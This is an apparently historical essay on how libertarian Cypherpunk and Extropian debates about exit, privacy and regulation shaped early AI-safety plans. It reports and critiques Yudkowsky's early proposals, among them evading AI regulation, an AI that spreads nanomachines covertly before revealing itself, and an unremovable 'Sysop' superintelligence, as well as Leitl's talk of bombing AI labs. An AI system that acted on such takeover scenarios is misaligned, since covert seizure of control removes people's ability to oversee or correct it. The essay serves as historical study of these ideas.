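This advice went with an argument about exit, a customer's freedom to leave. The argument held that a company, unlike a government, cannot compel people to deal with it, so customers it treats badly can go to a rival. If there is no rival, it is usually because the state has kept rivals out, so a lasting monopoly is the government's fault. May's complaint about the bar associations fits this last step, since he called them "officially sanctioned" guilds. The Extropians could find the general theory in libertarian books such as David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which More put on their reading list.

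In September 1996, Clint Barnett wrote on the Cypherpunks list that he was hardly a friend of the state, but that he also hated the thought of multinational corporations running the world for their own profit. Duncan Frissell replied that anyone who thought governments were less dangerous than companies "is nuts". He argued that governments take all their revenue by force and have nuclear weapons, while companies were shrinking and got most of their revenue by voluntary exchange.

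Frissell compared how governments and companies raise money and what weapons they own. He did not consider what a company might do with its money, such as buying influence over the government that has the weapons. He also claimed that companies were shrinking, but the largest technology companies have since grown.

On the Extropians list, John Clark (1996) wrote in *brin on privacy* that everything bad corporations had ever done was "little more than mischief" beside the evils of governments, because companies do not build death camps. The comparison is right about the twentieth century's worst crimes, but "mischief" is far too mild for the companies that shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, or for the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. Clark could have answered that these companies held charters from the state. That would preserve his contrast between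 companies and governments, but it would also mean that a company with a government's backing can be about as dangerous as a government.

Most members applied the rule consistently. When Dan Clemmensen asked how to stop an observer, "government or private", Clark answered in *The end of privacy?* (1998) that he wanted no privacy laws and would rely on technology. If somebody smarter got through his defences, he wrote, "then so be it."

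### Data-protection law

Most European countries had data-protection laws, which limit the records that companies and others may keep about people. The United States had no general law of this kind, and May did not want one. He argued in the Cyphernomicon that officials could enforce such a law only by entering homes and businesses and searching computers. Somebody who typed up a list of friends' telephone numbers might be breaking the law, and in many countries a bureaucrat would have to approve the Cypherpunks mailing list. He also noted that these laws usually exempted the government's own files. But he admitted that cypherpunks were ambivalent, since none of them liked other people monitoring them.

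May also objected to American limits, which required credit agencies to leave most debts out of their reports after seven years. He asked the Extropians "how dare anyone infringe my right" to consider older records. He expected offshore businesses to sell complete credit histories and lists of tenants who had not paid their rent. But the same remailers and digital cash that hid Alice from a seller of records would also hide that seller from anyone whose record was wrong.

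In November 1995, Cypherpunks subscribers compared European laws on personal data. Mats Bergstrom reported that Swedes needed official approval to keep any computer database about people, and that they broke this law on a huge scale while officials did nothing. Bill Frantz joked that the address book in his pocket must be illegal. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who worked at the World Wide Web Consortium, replied that it would be legal in Britain, where the law covered only computer records and let people keep e-mail addresses for sending e-mail. British law prohibited collecting data for one purpose and using it for another without permission.

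In a message to the Cypherpunks list, Hallam-Baker described private surveillance as a political danger. He thought the exemption for paper records had a sinister origin. He said senior Conservatives and their supporters paid for a private organisation that kept files on political dissidents, and that employers could pay to check job applicants against those files. He called this unacceptable in a democracy and thought it fell within the list's concerns. He also asked whether such groups should be able to buy details of people's spending from supermarkets.

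May's argument about enforcement has some merit. Sweden's law did require approval for innocent records, and Simon Spero told him that December that people mostly ignored the British law as well. But enforcing a data-protection law does not have to involve searching homes. It can begin with a complaint from the person in the file, as it could under the British system. In 2001 a contributor to the Extropians list explained that anyone in Britain could ask a company for the data it held on them, for a small fee, and have mistakes corrected, and that refusing was a crime. By then, amendments had removed the exemption for paper files that had angered Hallam-Baker and added exemptions for things like personal e-mail.

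### Spontaneous order and Microsoft

The Extropians had a more theoretical reason to trust markets, their principle of spontaneous order. In *Order Without Orderers*, More explained that a complex order can arise without a designer if all the parts of a system follow rules that have the right structure. For example, when a frost ruins part of the world's coffee crop, the price rises, so some people drink tea instead and growers elsewhere plant more coffee. The remaining coffee goes to those who will pay most for it, although hardly any of these people need to know about the frost.

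Max More applied the idea of spontaneous order to politics in *The Extropian Principles*, which he posted to the list on 25 July 1996. He counted biological evolution, ecosystems and the brain as spontaneous orders, and he thought the free market followed the same principle, although no pure free market yet existed. He rejected central control by experts because he thought no group of them could gather as much information as prices contain. He expected societies to move beyond democracy towards "a polycentric system of distributed power", with the market coordinating people's plans.

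Ben Goertzel, who had recently joined the list, answered two days later. He asked whether the state was also a spontaneous order, since he thought it had emerged without being imposed from outside, like thought patterns in a neural network or the regular cells that form in a heated fluid. He also doubted that free markets stay free, because they seem to drift into monopoly or dominance by a few firms. His example was Microsoft, which he thought dominated the software market "to everyone's detriment". He wanted some overall structure that would stop repressive governments and repressive corporations from emerging, and he suggested studying the question with computer simulations like the game SimCity.

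More replied the same day but left the question about the state to others. He defended the software market, where he saw tough competition between the Microsoft-Intel alliance and Apple's alliance with Motorola. He regretted only that Apple's managers had not been better at business. He also saw the internet as a huge new area of competition. Microsoft had just promised to open its ActiveX standard to an independent group, and More took this as proof that Netscape, Sun and others were keeping Microsoft in check. He asked whether software would be better if the government decided what companies could make and what they could charge, although Goertzel had not proposed that.

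Goertzel's point about the state is hard to answer if "spontaneous" only means unplanned. More could have replied that a state may arise without a plan but survives by force, and his principle did specify "voluntaristic" coordination. In that case the argument for markets depends on consent, and the comparison with brains and ecosystems adds very little support. Later events in the software market went partly against More. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its operating-system monopoly, in part through its conduct towards Netscape and Sun. The web and smartphones eventually weakened Microsoft's position, much as he expected, but by then the government had already sued the company.

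In August 1996 More planned to replace the principle with "Self-Ownership", but his draft two years later kept the principle and made it more openly pro-market. When Dan Fabulich objected that capitalism might not be the best possible system, More answered that he did not regard existing markets as optimal. He said they might be improved, for example, by better rules on liability or intellectual property, or by making people bear the costs they impose on others. He still wanted to keep the pro-market statement because it set Extropians apart from other transhumanists.

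That October, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with "Open Society". He now opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and accepted rigid hierarchies, including companies, as long as people were free to leave them. The movement's official principles now included the exit argument. Under these principles, a company's power would not count as the dangerous kind until the company began to coerce people, however large it became.

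Some Extropians continued to dispute this. Smigrodzki (2001), in *A response to Rafal Smigrodzki, Part 1*, argued that governments emerge spontaneously and that the upper classes will form one wherever none exists. He added that governments are not alone in using organised coercion, since loan sharks also enforce contracts. His opponent, an anarchist, conceded that medieval Iceland and the American West both ended up with governments, but thought better institutions could make this less likely. If Smigrodzki was right, taking power away from the state gives no lasting protection, because whoever is strongest afterwards can build another one.

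### David Brin's alternative

The science-fiction writer David Brin wanted ordinary people to be able to watch everyone with power, including company managers. He set out the idea in *Wired* in December 1996, argued about it on the Extropians list that month, and expanded it in his book *The Transparent Society* (1998).

Brin, in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's first chapter, asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamppost and very little street crime. In the first city, the pictures go only to the police. In the second, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including the ones inside police headquarters, though some indoor places have no cameras. Brin thought the cameras were coming whatever the law said, so people could choose only who would control them. But Brin also counted companies among the watchers in the first city, writing that "only big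 business, the state, and certain well-heeled criminals" had the power to watch there.

Brin accused Hal Finney of one-sidedness. He listed five dangerous centres of power: government, "aristo-oligarchies", criminals, religions and the technical elite. "You ONLY talk about government!" he complained, and he warned that the other four would use the cypherpunks' tools to conspire. In an earlier message he had pointed out that Finney supported laws forcing government agencies to open their files, and that somebody who feared corporate oligarchs might want the same view into a company's management.

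This was a mostly fair description of Finney's side of the argument. Finney had replied that people often gain freedom by getting away from whoever controls them. He mentioned the American colonists, the Jews whom Nazi Germany identified before it murdered them, and Burmese resistance groups who had written to thank his employer for privacy software. He also mentioned people who leave a stultifying small town for the city, but nearly all his other examples were about governments.

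Finney had a better argument about compulsion. He recalled that in an early draft of the book, Brin had considered forbidding any message that the average person could not read. Finney was willing to wait and see whether technology would favour privacy, but he objected to anyone stopping him from using encryption. Brin said he would not ban encryption. He expected people to come to see secrecy as shameful, especially in the powerful, and he counted on employees to leak what their employers hid. He even wanted to protect anonymous whistle-blowers.

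This left open why the powerful would agree to be watched. Hanson (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, accepted that a huge loss of privacy was coming, but asked why Brin thought street cameras were inevitable while cameras in police stations were a matter of choice. Brin replied that he could not understand the question. Clark (1996), in a second post called *Brin on privacy*, thought watching the powerful was unworkable, because no president would let the public watch him at work, and said that raging against centres of power was like "raging against electromagnetism".

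Wei Dai made the strongest version of this objection in November 1997. He wrote that if privacy became expensive, only the rich and powerful would have it, because they could afford private messengers and bug-proof offices. Whoever paid for the cameras and codebreaking would use them for their own purposes and have no reason to share the results. He concluded that campaigning for a transparent society would make a surveillance society much more likely and had little chance of bringing transparency. Damien Sullivan replied in Brin's defence that technology favoured the spies, and that rich people who hid things would attract attention.

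Dai's reasoning applies to a company that owns the cameras as well as to a government, so one of the most committed cypherpunks was looking beyond the state. He was probably right about the incentives. The cryptographer Schneier later wrote in *Privacy and Power* (2008) that Brin's argument had a "glossy appeal" and that people could easily mistake it for a solution. Even if both sides can see everything, they may not be able to do much with it. A bank can refuse a customer a loan after studying their accounts, but a customer who examines the bank's accounts usually has no comparable power.

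Brin had some support on the Extropians list. Lee Daniel Crocker admired encryption but found the cypherpunks "a bit juvenile and paranoid". By August 1998 Finney was describing Brin's proposal more sympathetically and mentioned that Brin wanted cameras in corporate boardrooms. Finney's main worry was now that a majority could use perfect law enforcement to impose conventional morality on everyone else.

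### When a customer can leave

The exit argument works when customers know what a company is doing, have an alternative, can switch to it easily, and are free of the company's power once they leave. Somebody who disliked an internet provider in 1996 could often choose another, and encryption and remailers would keep either one from learning much. But in *Our Data, Ourselves*, Schneier argued that most people who use grocery club cards or click through privacy policies either do not realise how much privacy they are losing or have no real choice.

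Network effects can keep people on a service even when a better rival exists. Suppose Alice has N friends on a messaging service, and being able to reach each of them is worth b dollars a month to her. A new service has better privacy, which she values at q dollars a month, but none of her friends use it. If she moves alone, she gains q and loses bN, so she moves only if q > bN. With fifty friends at a dollar each, the better privacy would have to be worth more than fifty dollars a month to her. If everyone moved together, each of them would gain q and lose nothing. So when q is positive but smaller than bN, they would all be better off moving together, but none of them would move alone.

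Alice can make leaving easier by using both services for a while, and new services sometimes replace old ones. But in this example the old service keeps its customers without force or help from the state, which contradicts the last step of the exit argument. The customers could all have joined freely.

Being able to leave a company does not protect people who were never its customers. The dissidents in Hallam-Baker's example had no contract to cancel with the organisation that kept files on them. The organisation did earn its money through voluntary exchange, as Frissell would have required, but with employers. Hughes's advice to reveal as little as possible does not help much either, because people cannot take part in politics or hold a job without others learning their names.

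The distinction between companies and governments also weakens when a company supplies the government. AT&T had already changed a telephone to suit the NSA, and Brin found a case involving location records. In late 1997 it emerged that Swiss police had secretly tracked mobile-phone users through a computer at the phone company Swisscom, which could locate subscribers to within a few hundred metres. Swisscom collected the records as part of its ordinary business, and the police used them in several investigations. Switching companies would not have helped much because, as Brin noted, phone networks worldwide used the same technology.

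Hughes had written that a provider needs to know only how to deliver a message and what the customer owes. To deliver a call to a mobile phone, the provider must know roughly where the phone is, even if the call is encrypted. Even if a cypherpunk bought the phone with cash and never gave a name, the addresses where it spent every night and every working day would soon identify its owner.

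## How did distrust of government shape the first plans for safe AI?

Distrust of government led Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote some of the first detailed plans for safe AI, to oppose regulation and leave the most important decisions to the engineers building the system. His main texts date from 1999 to 2001, just before and after he co-founded the Singularity Institute. They kept the mailing lists' preference for voluntary action, but he also opposed regulation for reasons that had little to do with libertarian politics. He believed that a more dangerous technology was about to arrive, and that no official could tell whether an AI was safe.

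### The Plan to Singularity

Nanotechnology was the more dangerous technology. In these debates, the word meant tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, including weapons and copies of themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that nanotechnological war would destroy the world unless somebody intervened. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop the weapons, keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent this if it arrived in time, so he wanted one by 2010, preferably 2005.

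Yudkowsky planned to write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone could read and improve. Businesses would adopt early versions to make programming cheaper, and an industry would grow around the software. A nonprofit would then pay for the last stage, the seed AI.

| Group | What Yudkowsky wanted from them | What he feared from them |
|---|---|---|
| Rich supporters in Silicon Valley | Money for the institute | Losing their nerve and meddling with the design |
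| Programmers | Volunteer work, and later the decisive choices about the AI | Honest mistakes |
| Company heads | Willingness to use AI | Patents and private standards that would slow the project |
| Owners of supercomputers | Belief in the project, or a blind eye, when the AI was ready to run | Nothing in particular |
| Politicians | No interference | Bans, regulation and disclosure rules |
| The wider public | Little attention, for as long as possible | Panic and opposition |

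He admitted that such a smooth path was probably impossible, because it would work only if hardly anyone outside a minority of technology enthusiasts heard about the Singularity and believed in it.

Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as an end to government funding or a requirement to disclose research. He still wanted his supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. If necessary, the project would move to Australia or China, or go underground in cypherpunk fashion, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He also dropped an earlier plan to run the finished AI on computers all over the internet, largely because it would offer regulators and protesters a tempting target.

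The plan also describes private companies as a danger, but mainly to the project's speed. Yudkowsky's "nightmare" was that somebody would patent an algorithm that every thinking machine needed, because a patent lasted twenty years and he thought humanity had less time than that. He also worried that large software vendors would take over his open standards, and he rejected venture capital partly because investors would probably insist on keeping the design private.

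He considered only in passing what a company might do with decisive power. In a passage about nanotechnology arriving first, he asked whether a government or company that had gained ultimate power would hand it to a group of incorruptible people, and answered, "Not in today's world." So he knew a company might end up in that position and didn't expect it to behave better than a government, but he drew no conclusion about who should build the AI.

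### The engineers and the board

Yudkowsky gave much more thought to who would control his own institute. He imagined that when he told its board of directors the seed AI was almost ready, the rich funders on the board would panic. They might stop the project or insist on something like Asimov's Laws, the fixed rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable.

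He answered that the deepest questions about the AI were engineering questions, and that nobody should have the power to settle them politically. He ruled out decisions by the board, by a vote of his supporters, or even by a vote of the whole planet. If a committee could choose the AI's goals, he asked, why not the government, and why shouldn't every television commentator second-guess the choice? He expected to sit on the board himself, and still wanted it to have as little power as possible.

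Yudkowsky proposed to protect the engineers by publishing the code and the institute's accounts, and by writing contracts that let staff leave together without penalty. If the board interfered too much, the engineers could "pack up our code and leave". Extropians had made the same exit argument about companies, and Yudkowsky used it to restrain the managers of a nonprofit. This plan might well have worked against a bad board, although he admitted that starting a new institute would be difficult.

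The plan gave people outside the institute no protection from the engineers. At the end, the AI designs nanotechnology, and the machines spread quietly around the world. The AI reveals itself only when there are enough machines to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. Yudkowsky intended and expected this to save lives. But a few people would have changed who controlled the planet without asking anyone, and nobody could have moved elsewhere to avoid it.

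After the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, so a private research team would design it and the institute no longer planned to work in the open. He kept the old strategy as a fallback. None of the changes he listed concerned regulation, but dropping open source weakened his safeguard against a bad board, because engineers who left could no longer take a public copy of the code with them.

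### The Principle of Nonsuppression

In September 1999 some Extropians were less opposed to restrictions than Yudkowsky. Edwin Evans wrote that he would not "rail against" a government ban on developing nanotechnology. He argued that a ban might be quite effective because the work needed so much money and organisation, and that delay would make regulation harder and more dangerous. Den Otter, another list member, ran a website that described conscious AI as one of the biggest liabilities and wanted people to monitor the research and curb it if necessary.

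Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that the two camps might be too busy sabotaging each other to prevent a disaster. He added that Iraq might get nanotechnology before the United States, and that an AI project might have to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction". He suggested a rule against trying to suppress technologies, though he said he was still unsure about it. His e-mail signature at the time included "Voting for Libertarians".

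By January 2000, Yudkowsky was sure enough of his rule against suppressing technology to publish it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He wrote that his movement had grown out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", the wish to combine human enhancement with a society in which markets replace the state. He traced that wish to libertarian science fiction, and said people with this background felt very strongly about attempts to suppress technology. But he added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", and gave four reasons for the rule that did not depend on that heritage.

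He argued on pragmatic grounds that if the Western democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. Bans do sometimes have this effect. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. But the argument holds only if those who ignore a ban can do the research without help from the countries that obey it. If Evans was right about the cost, a ban in the richest countries would delay everyone, and a few years' delay might be worthwhile.

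Den Otter raised nuclear weapons as a counterexample. He thought that without efforts to stop their spread "we probably wouldn't be here right now", and that big governments, stupid as they might be, were fairly good at keeping the world stable. Yudkowsky accepted the example. He opposed suppressing the development of a dangerous technology but fully supported suppressing its proliferation afterwards.

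That distinction is hard to maintain, because other countries call it proliferation when a second country researches a bomb. In practice, the rule lets the first developer go ahead and then has somebody stop all the others by force. Yudkowsky said this might be Zyvex, a private company working on nanotechnology. Once it had succeeded, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" to keep anyone else from getting the technology, although he doubted that it had the resources. He thought the good side should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

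Den Otter called this an excellent idea and labeled the remark bitter sarcasm. He would not trust even the United States with absolute power, because he expected it to become a nasty dictatorship. "What kind of dictatorship do you propose anyway?" he asked. He also thought Zyvex would stand little chance unless it built an AI, in which case the AI would be the conqueror. He preferred to dissuade individual scientists from dangerous work, and he made joking threats against any who would not listen. He did not count on governments to stop them.

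Yudkowsky's remark about Zyvex is the best evidence in these texts that the early AI risk writers overlooked private power, although it was one line in a quick e-mail. A government that conquered the world would have been the Extropians' worst fear, but Yudkowsky was willing to let a friendly company do it. Den Otter objected the next day, which is evidence against applying the charge to the whole list.

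Yudkowsky applied the prisoner's dilemma to the AI and nanotechnology camps. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose each camp scores 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both sabotage, while a camp that sabotages a peaceful rival scores 4 and the rival scores 0. Each is tempted to sabotage, so both get 1 instead of 3. Yudkowsky wanted the camps to agree to leave each other alone, with retaliation against anyone who broke the agreement. He had already warned that if den Otter's side got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for laws against nanotechnology.

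The agreement works if each side can accept the other's technology. But Yudkowsky was writing about people who believed the other technology would destroy the world, so a peaceful race that the other side won would be worth nothing to them. Den Otter made this point when he said that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, "but so would letting you do your AI thing". The scores also leave out everyone in neither camp.

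Yudkowsky's warning about technophobia was more openly political. He wrote that anyone who asked Congress for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that also covered AI. In the 1999 thread, den Otter had doubted that anyone would ban such research with so much money at stake. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether strong encryption was an example of this. He was using the government's treatment of encryption to predict its treatment of AI, which directly links the cypherpunks' fight to the early arguments about AI.

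The precedent was weaker than he thought. Within months the government had relaxed its export rules on encryption, partly because of the money at stake. The United States also regulates medicines, aircraft and nuclear power under separate laws, and regulating one has not usually led to a general law against new technology. His milder claim, that anyone who investigated nanotechnology would soon read about AI too, was more plausible.

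He objected to suppressing technologies on ethical grounds, and compared it to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He argued that people should not trust themselves to know which technologies to stop, and that good ends cannot justify coercive means because they often fail to materialise. He could not be sure that he understood the future better than the people developing a dangerous technology, and for all he knew, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

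This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but Yudkowsky applied it mostly to people who wanted to stop something. Building a machine to take charge of the world also means acting on an uncertain forecast, with far larger consequences than asking for a delay. Under the neighbouring Principle of Globalism, supporters were supposed to want the Singularity for everybody, but wanting a good outcome for others doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

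### Leitl's nuclear threat

A year later Eugene Leitl, an Extropian who worked on molecular circuitry, proposed a much harsher way of stopping AI. In late September 2000, in a thread about why an AI would want to be friendly, Leitl predicted that the first AI on the network would copy itself from computer to computer like a worm. The copies would spread faster than anyone could add machines, so they would soon compete for resources. Another participant imagined thousands of students trying to build AIs in dormitories and living rooms and using encryption to hide their programs. He or she thought humans might have to accept this as inevitable.

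Leitl wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if there was a convincing threat, and that this should be standard procedure for dangers on the scale of Armageddon. He compared himself to the Peacers, the rulers in a Vernor Vinge novel who suppress advanced technology to prevent another war.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running the facility, who would have had the skill to create an AI and might have spent a long time making it friendly. Yudkowsky accepted that voting and laws are the best way for people to live together, because they deal with each other repeatedly. But he thought one group would create one mind, which would create the Singularity. He argued that the best available course for a single engineering decision was to trust the engineer and minimise coercion. He was willing to trust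 the good intentions of any AI programmer who had not shown himself untrustworthy.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was willing to trust "to good intentions", but corrected himself less than an hour later, explaining that he trusted the intentions but did not think they were enough. He was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever would build the first AI. He also believed that any system of coercion would make things worse, and hoped that "we are all free-enterprisers here". That left him to write down what he knew about Friendly AI and try to build one first.

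His argument about the single decision is only half right. Elections work partly because voters can remove a bad government later, which they can't do after an irreversible choice. But engineers also earn trust through repetition. People trust bridge builders because thousands of bridges have stood up and the profession has studied those that fell, and an engineer who gets only one attempt has no such record.

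Robin Hanson objected on libertarian grounds the same afternoon. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had refused to rely on the "EarthWeb" because people can be stupid about emotional questions. The EarthWeb was an imagined network in which markets, ordinary people and increasingly capable software would make decisions together. Now he was asking everyone to rely on scientists because they were benevolent. Hanson called this "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional science officer in *Star Trek*. Hanson argued that if the public believed scientists knew best, it would defer to them in a market anyway. Since it might not, Yudkowsky was imposing a choice that people would not make for themselves.

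This objection was good because Yudkowsky had counted bombs and regulations as coercion, but not creating a mind that would settle everyone's future. Hanson also supported free enterprise as much as anyone on the list, so libertarian principles did not necessarily lead people to trust the engineer.

Leitl defended himself by comparing the possible mistakes. If he was wrong, some researchers who wouldn't listen would die, but if the researchers were wrong, everyone on Earth might die, and perhaps the inhabitants of other planets. Counting only lives, destroying a laboratory of a hundred people would save more lives on average than it took if the AI had more than about a one in sixty million chance of killing all six billion people on Earth. A nuclear weapon would also kill people nearby, whom Leitl left out, but even a million deaths would raise the threshold to only one in six thousand.

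Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's mistake could also kill everyone, through "grey goo", runaway self-copying machines that a friendly AI might have stopped. If q is the probability that the AI would have saved everyone from some other catastrophe, the condition becomes (p − q)N > n. The number of researchers then hardly matters. Whether the condition holds depends almost entirely on whether the AI is more likely to destroy the world or to save it, which neither man could reliably estimate.

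Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if everybody followed Leitl's rule. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb the headquarters of Monsanto, the company that sold them. Anyone who trusted AI more than nanotechnology could kill Leitl for working on the wrong one. And if Leitl was wrong about a laboratory, he would have committed murder.

Leitl answered that he would treat credible developers of grey goo the same way, but that modified crops were not nearly dangerous enough to count. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before an attack, but accepted that errors were unavoidable. He applied the rule to himself as well. He also suggested moving as many people as possible into habitats away from Earth, though he admitted this would help little against a superintelligence.

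Asking for several opinions before acting is a first step toward an inspection system, which could have been an alternative to both bombing a laboratory and trusting it. Leitl did not develop the idea, and Yudkowsky had already rejected any system of coercion, which would rule out compulsory inspection.

Hal Finney listed four conditions for a self-improving AI to destroy humanity. The method would have to produce an AI, and that AI would have to keep improving without reaching a bottleneck, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. Finney doubted each of these. For example, an AI's design might become complicated faster than the AI became intelligent, making each improvement harder to find than the last. He even questioned whether it would be entirely bad if a more intelligent and curious form of life replaced humanity.

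Finney's list weakens Leitl's arithmetic less than it seems to. If each of the four steps has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of disaster is one in sixteen. With six billion people, that is an expected 375 million deaths, still far more than an attack would cause. Finney's better point was that someone as uncertain about the future as Leitl should not trust his own judgement enough to take an irreversible step.

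As the argument wound down, Leitl said on 2 October that it had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold", and asked Yudkowsky to reassess whether his project would really produce what he wanted. Yudkowsky replied that before the final step, his team would watch the AI's behaviour and judge whether it met two requirements. It would have to handle ambiguous cases sensibly, and stay friendly through at least one unaided change to its own philosophy or design.

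When Yudkowsky pressed Leitl about Leitl's own research on computer hardware, he compared it to genetic engineering, which can cure a child of leukaemia or make a weapon. The comparison is fair, but Leitl had not offered the same defence to people who worked on AI. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, thought Leitl's whole attitude came from fear and kept him from looking for a positive way to guide what was coming.

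At least one Extropian, Leitl, considered an AI laboratory so dangerous that he was prepared to destroy it. He feared that the researchers would lose control of their AI, not that they would use it to rule everyone else. Yudkowsky worried about the same accident because he doubted the competence of whoever came first. He assumed good intentions, which mostly removed deliberate abuse from the discussion.

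### Policy in *Creating Friendly AI*

The following June, Yudkowsky (2001) published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his fullest account of how to design a benevolent AI. In a chapter on policy near the end, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

Most of his case against regulation was technical. He expected legislators to choose whatever rules sounded most reassuring, such as unbreakable laws built into the machine, and he thought these would fail once an AI could rewrite itself. He also thought courts could not check what mattered. An inspector can see whether a nanotechnological device encrypts its blueprint, but not whether an AI's programmers have been honest with themselves about why they chose a design. He compared this to a law requiring clear, modular programs. Programmers who understood modularity would already write that way,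 and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to make an AI safe. A review board would be useful only if it understood the problem better than at least one of the leading projects, and if its interference with the others did not do more harm than good. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project for themselves, perhaps with the help of published tests.

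These objections would be serious even to someone who liked governments. Yudkowsky extended them to academics and "elderly but distinguished scientists", and he had earlier refused to let his own board decide, so he distrusted almost anyone with authority over the engineers, in or out of government. But the objections apply mainly to laws that prescribe how to make an AI friendly. Lawmakers would need much less theory to limit who may build an AI or to require developers to report what they are doing. Yudkowsky was also optimistic about the brightest researchers, since people who are good at building an AI won't necessarily be careful with it.

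Bill Joy, a computer scientist, argued in *Wired* in 2000 for relinquishment, the proposal that humanity should give up its most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we", writing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could also end world hunger. He suggested abolishing nuclear weapons first as a test. Without that unity, he argued, computers would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of countries outside the agreement, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement.

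So far, the most capable AI systems have come from a few very well-funded organisations, which fits Evans's argument about cost better than Yudkowsky's hacker scenario. But the computing power needed for any given ability tends to fall, so Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right. He later came to support an international treaty against building superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky also recognised that competition between developers could be dangerous. He thought cheaper computing would make it easier to build an AI, but not a friendly one. If computing power became extremely abundant, safety would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

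He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why the number of projects matters. If each project independently has a probability c of cheating, the chance that none of n projects cheats is (1 − c)ⁿ. If c is 5 per cent, that chance is about 60 per cent for ten projects and 0.6 per cent for a hundred. So by his own reasoning, a law that kept the number of projects small could have helped even if no legislator understood Friendly AI, provided it did not drive the other projects into hiding. He said only that one would have to hope all the competent projects cared about safety.

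Yudkowsky allowed that commercial projects might take less care than nonprofit ones, but he didn't examine what a company would want its AI to do. Bill Hibbard criticized this omission in *SIAI critique*, arguing that corporations and governments would give AIs their own values. Yudkowsky expected a truly Friendly AI to outgrow its makers' mistakes and perhaps become the Sysop he had conjectured earlier, so the intentions of the company that built it would matter less.

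He recommended selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and supporting its development. This policy needed no majority or political power, and each new supporter would do some good immediately. The institute was already following it by spreading his theory among other AI projects and starting its own project, which also added a competitor to the race.

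## Why did some Extropians see a protective superintelligence as a tyrant?

Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been a single authority that nobody could vote out or overpower, and that people could perhaps leave only in an emergency. Extropians had spent a decade objecting to governments with less control over people, and some now feared the AI as a tyrant too. Yudkowsky offered the Sysop as protection, but between 2000 and 2002 his critics called it a theocracy, an overlord and a despot. He replied that they were mistaking a machine for a human chief.

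### The Sysop Scenario

The case for a Sysop began with weapons that one person could use to kill everybody. Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, wrote in August 2001 that "all it takes is one Blight to wipe us out", referring to a malevolent superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel. If six billion people each owned a technology that could end the world, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the chance that nobody used it that year would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, where n is six billion, or about 0.25%.

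Mutual threats had restrained the nuclear powers, but Yudkowsky didn't expect them to work with nanotechnology or between "Powers", the list's word for superintelligent beings. People might escape a nanotechnological war by leaving the planet, but he wrote that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough from a hostile Power. He thought a peace treaty was necessary, but he trusted no human to enforce it. He therefore settled on a single enforcer that would be more intelligent than anyone it protected.

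In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that people would probably access the physical world only through a "Sysop API". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests one program can make of another. When a word processor requests that a file be saved, the operating system saves it unless the program lacks permission. Similarly, a person would ask for a change in the world, and the Sysop would make it unless it harmed somebody who had not agreed. Yudkowsky later wrote that anyone who pointed a gun at him would get an error message.

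He and Brian Atkins explained the rules piecemeal over two years:

| What somebody wants to do | What the Sysop does |
|---|---|
| Form a government with willing citizens | Allows it |
| Rewire their own brain | Allows it, and offers help |
| Shoot somebody who has not agreed to it | Blocks the shot |
| Think about shooting somebody | Leaves the thought alone |
| Run a simulated hell with conscious victims | Blocks it |
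| Get rid of the Sysop | Agrees only if they convince it that this is the friendliest course |

In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked whether someone could leave the Sysop, alone or with a friend, and whether all the inhabitants together could abandon it. Yudkowsky answered that if some catastrophe broke the arrangement, the Sysop would stop being a Sysop, and people could leave in a lifeboat without it. He added that torture and child abuse might then return. He did not clearly offer anyone a way out in normal times, because his premise was that anyone outside the Sysop's reach could build the next Blight.

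A pseudonymous blogger recalls in *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) that only five people came when Yudkowsky presented the idea at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. If that is right, most people who argued with him about it did so by e-mail.

### Den Otter wants to be the Power

Den Otter, who had objected to letting a nanotechnology company conquer the world, wanted to become a superintelligence rather than be protected by one. In March 2000 he proposed that a group of people upload themselves together, moving their minds from their brains into computers. They would test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and run it with "dumb" computers that had no goals of their own. Each person might then leave Earth in a separate capsule.

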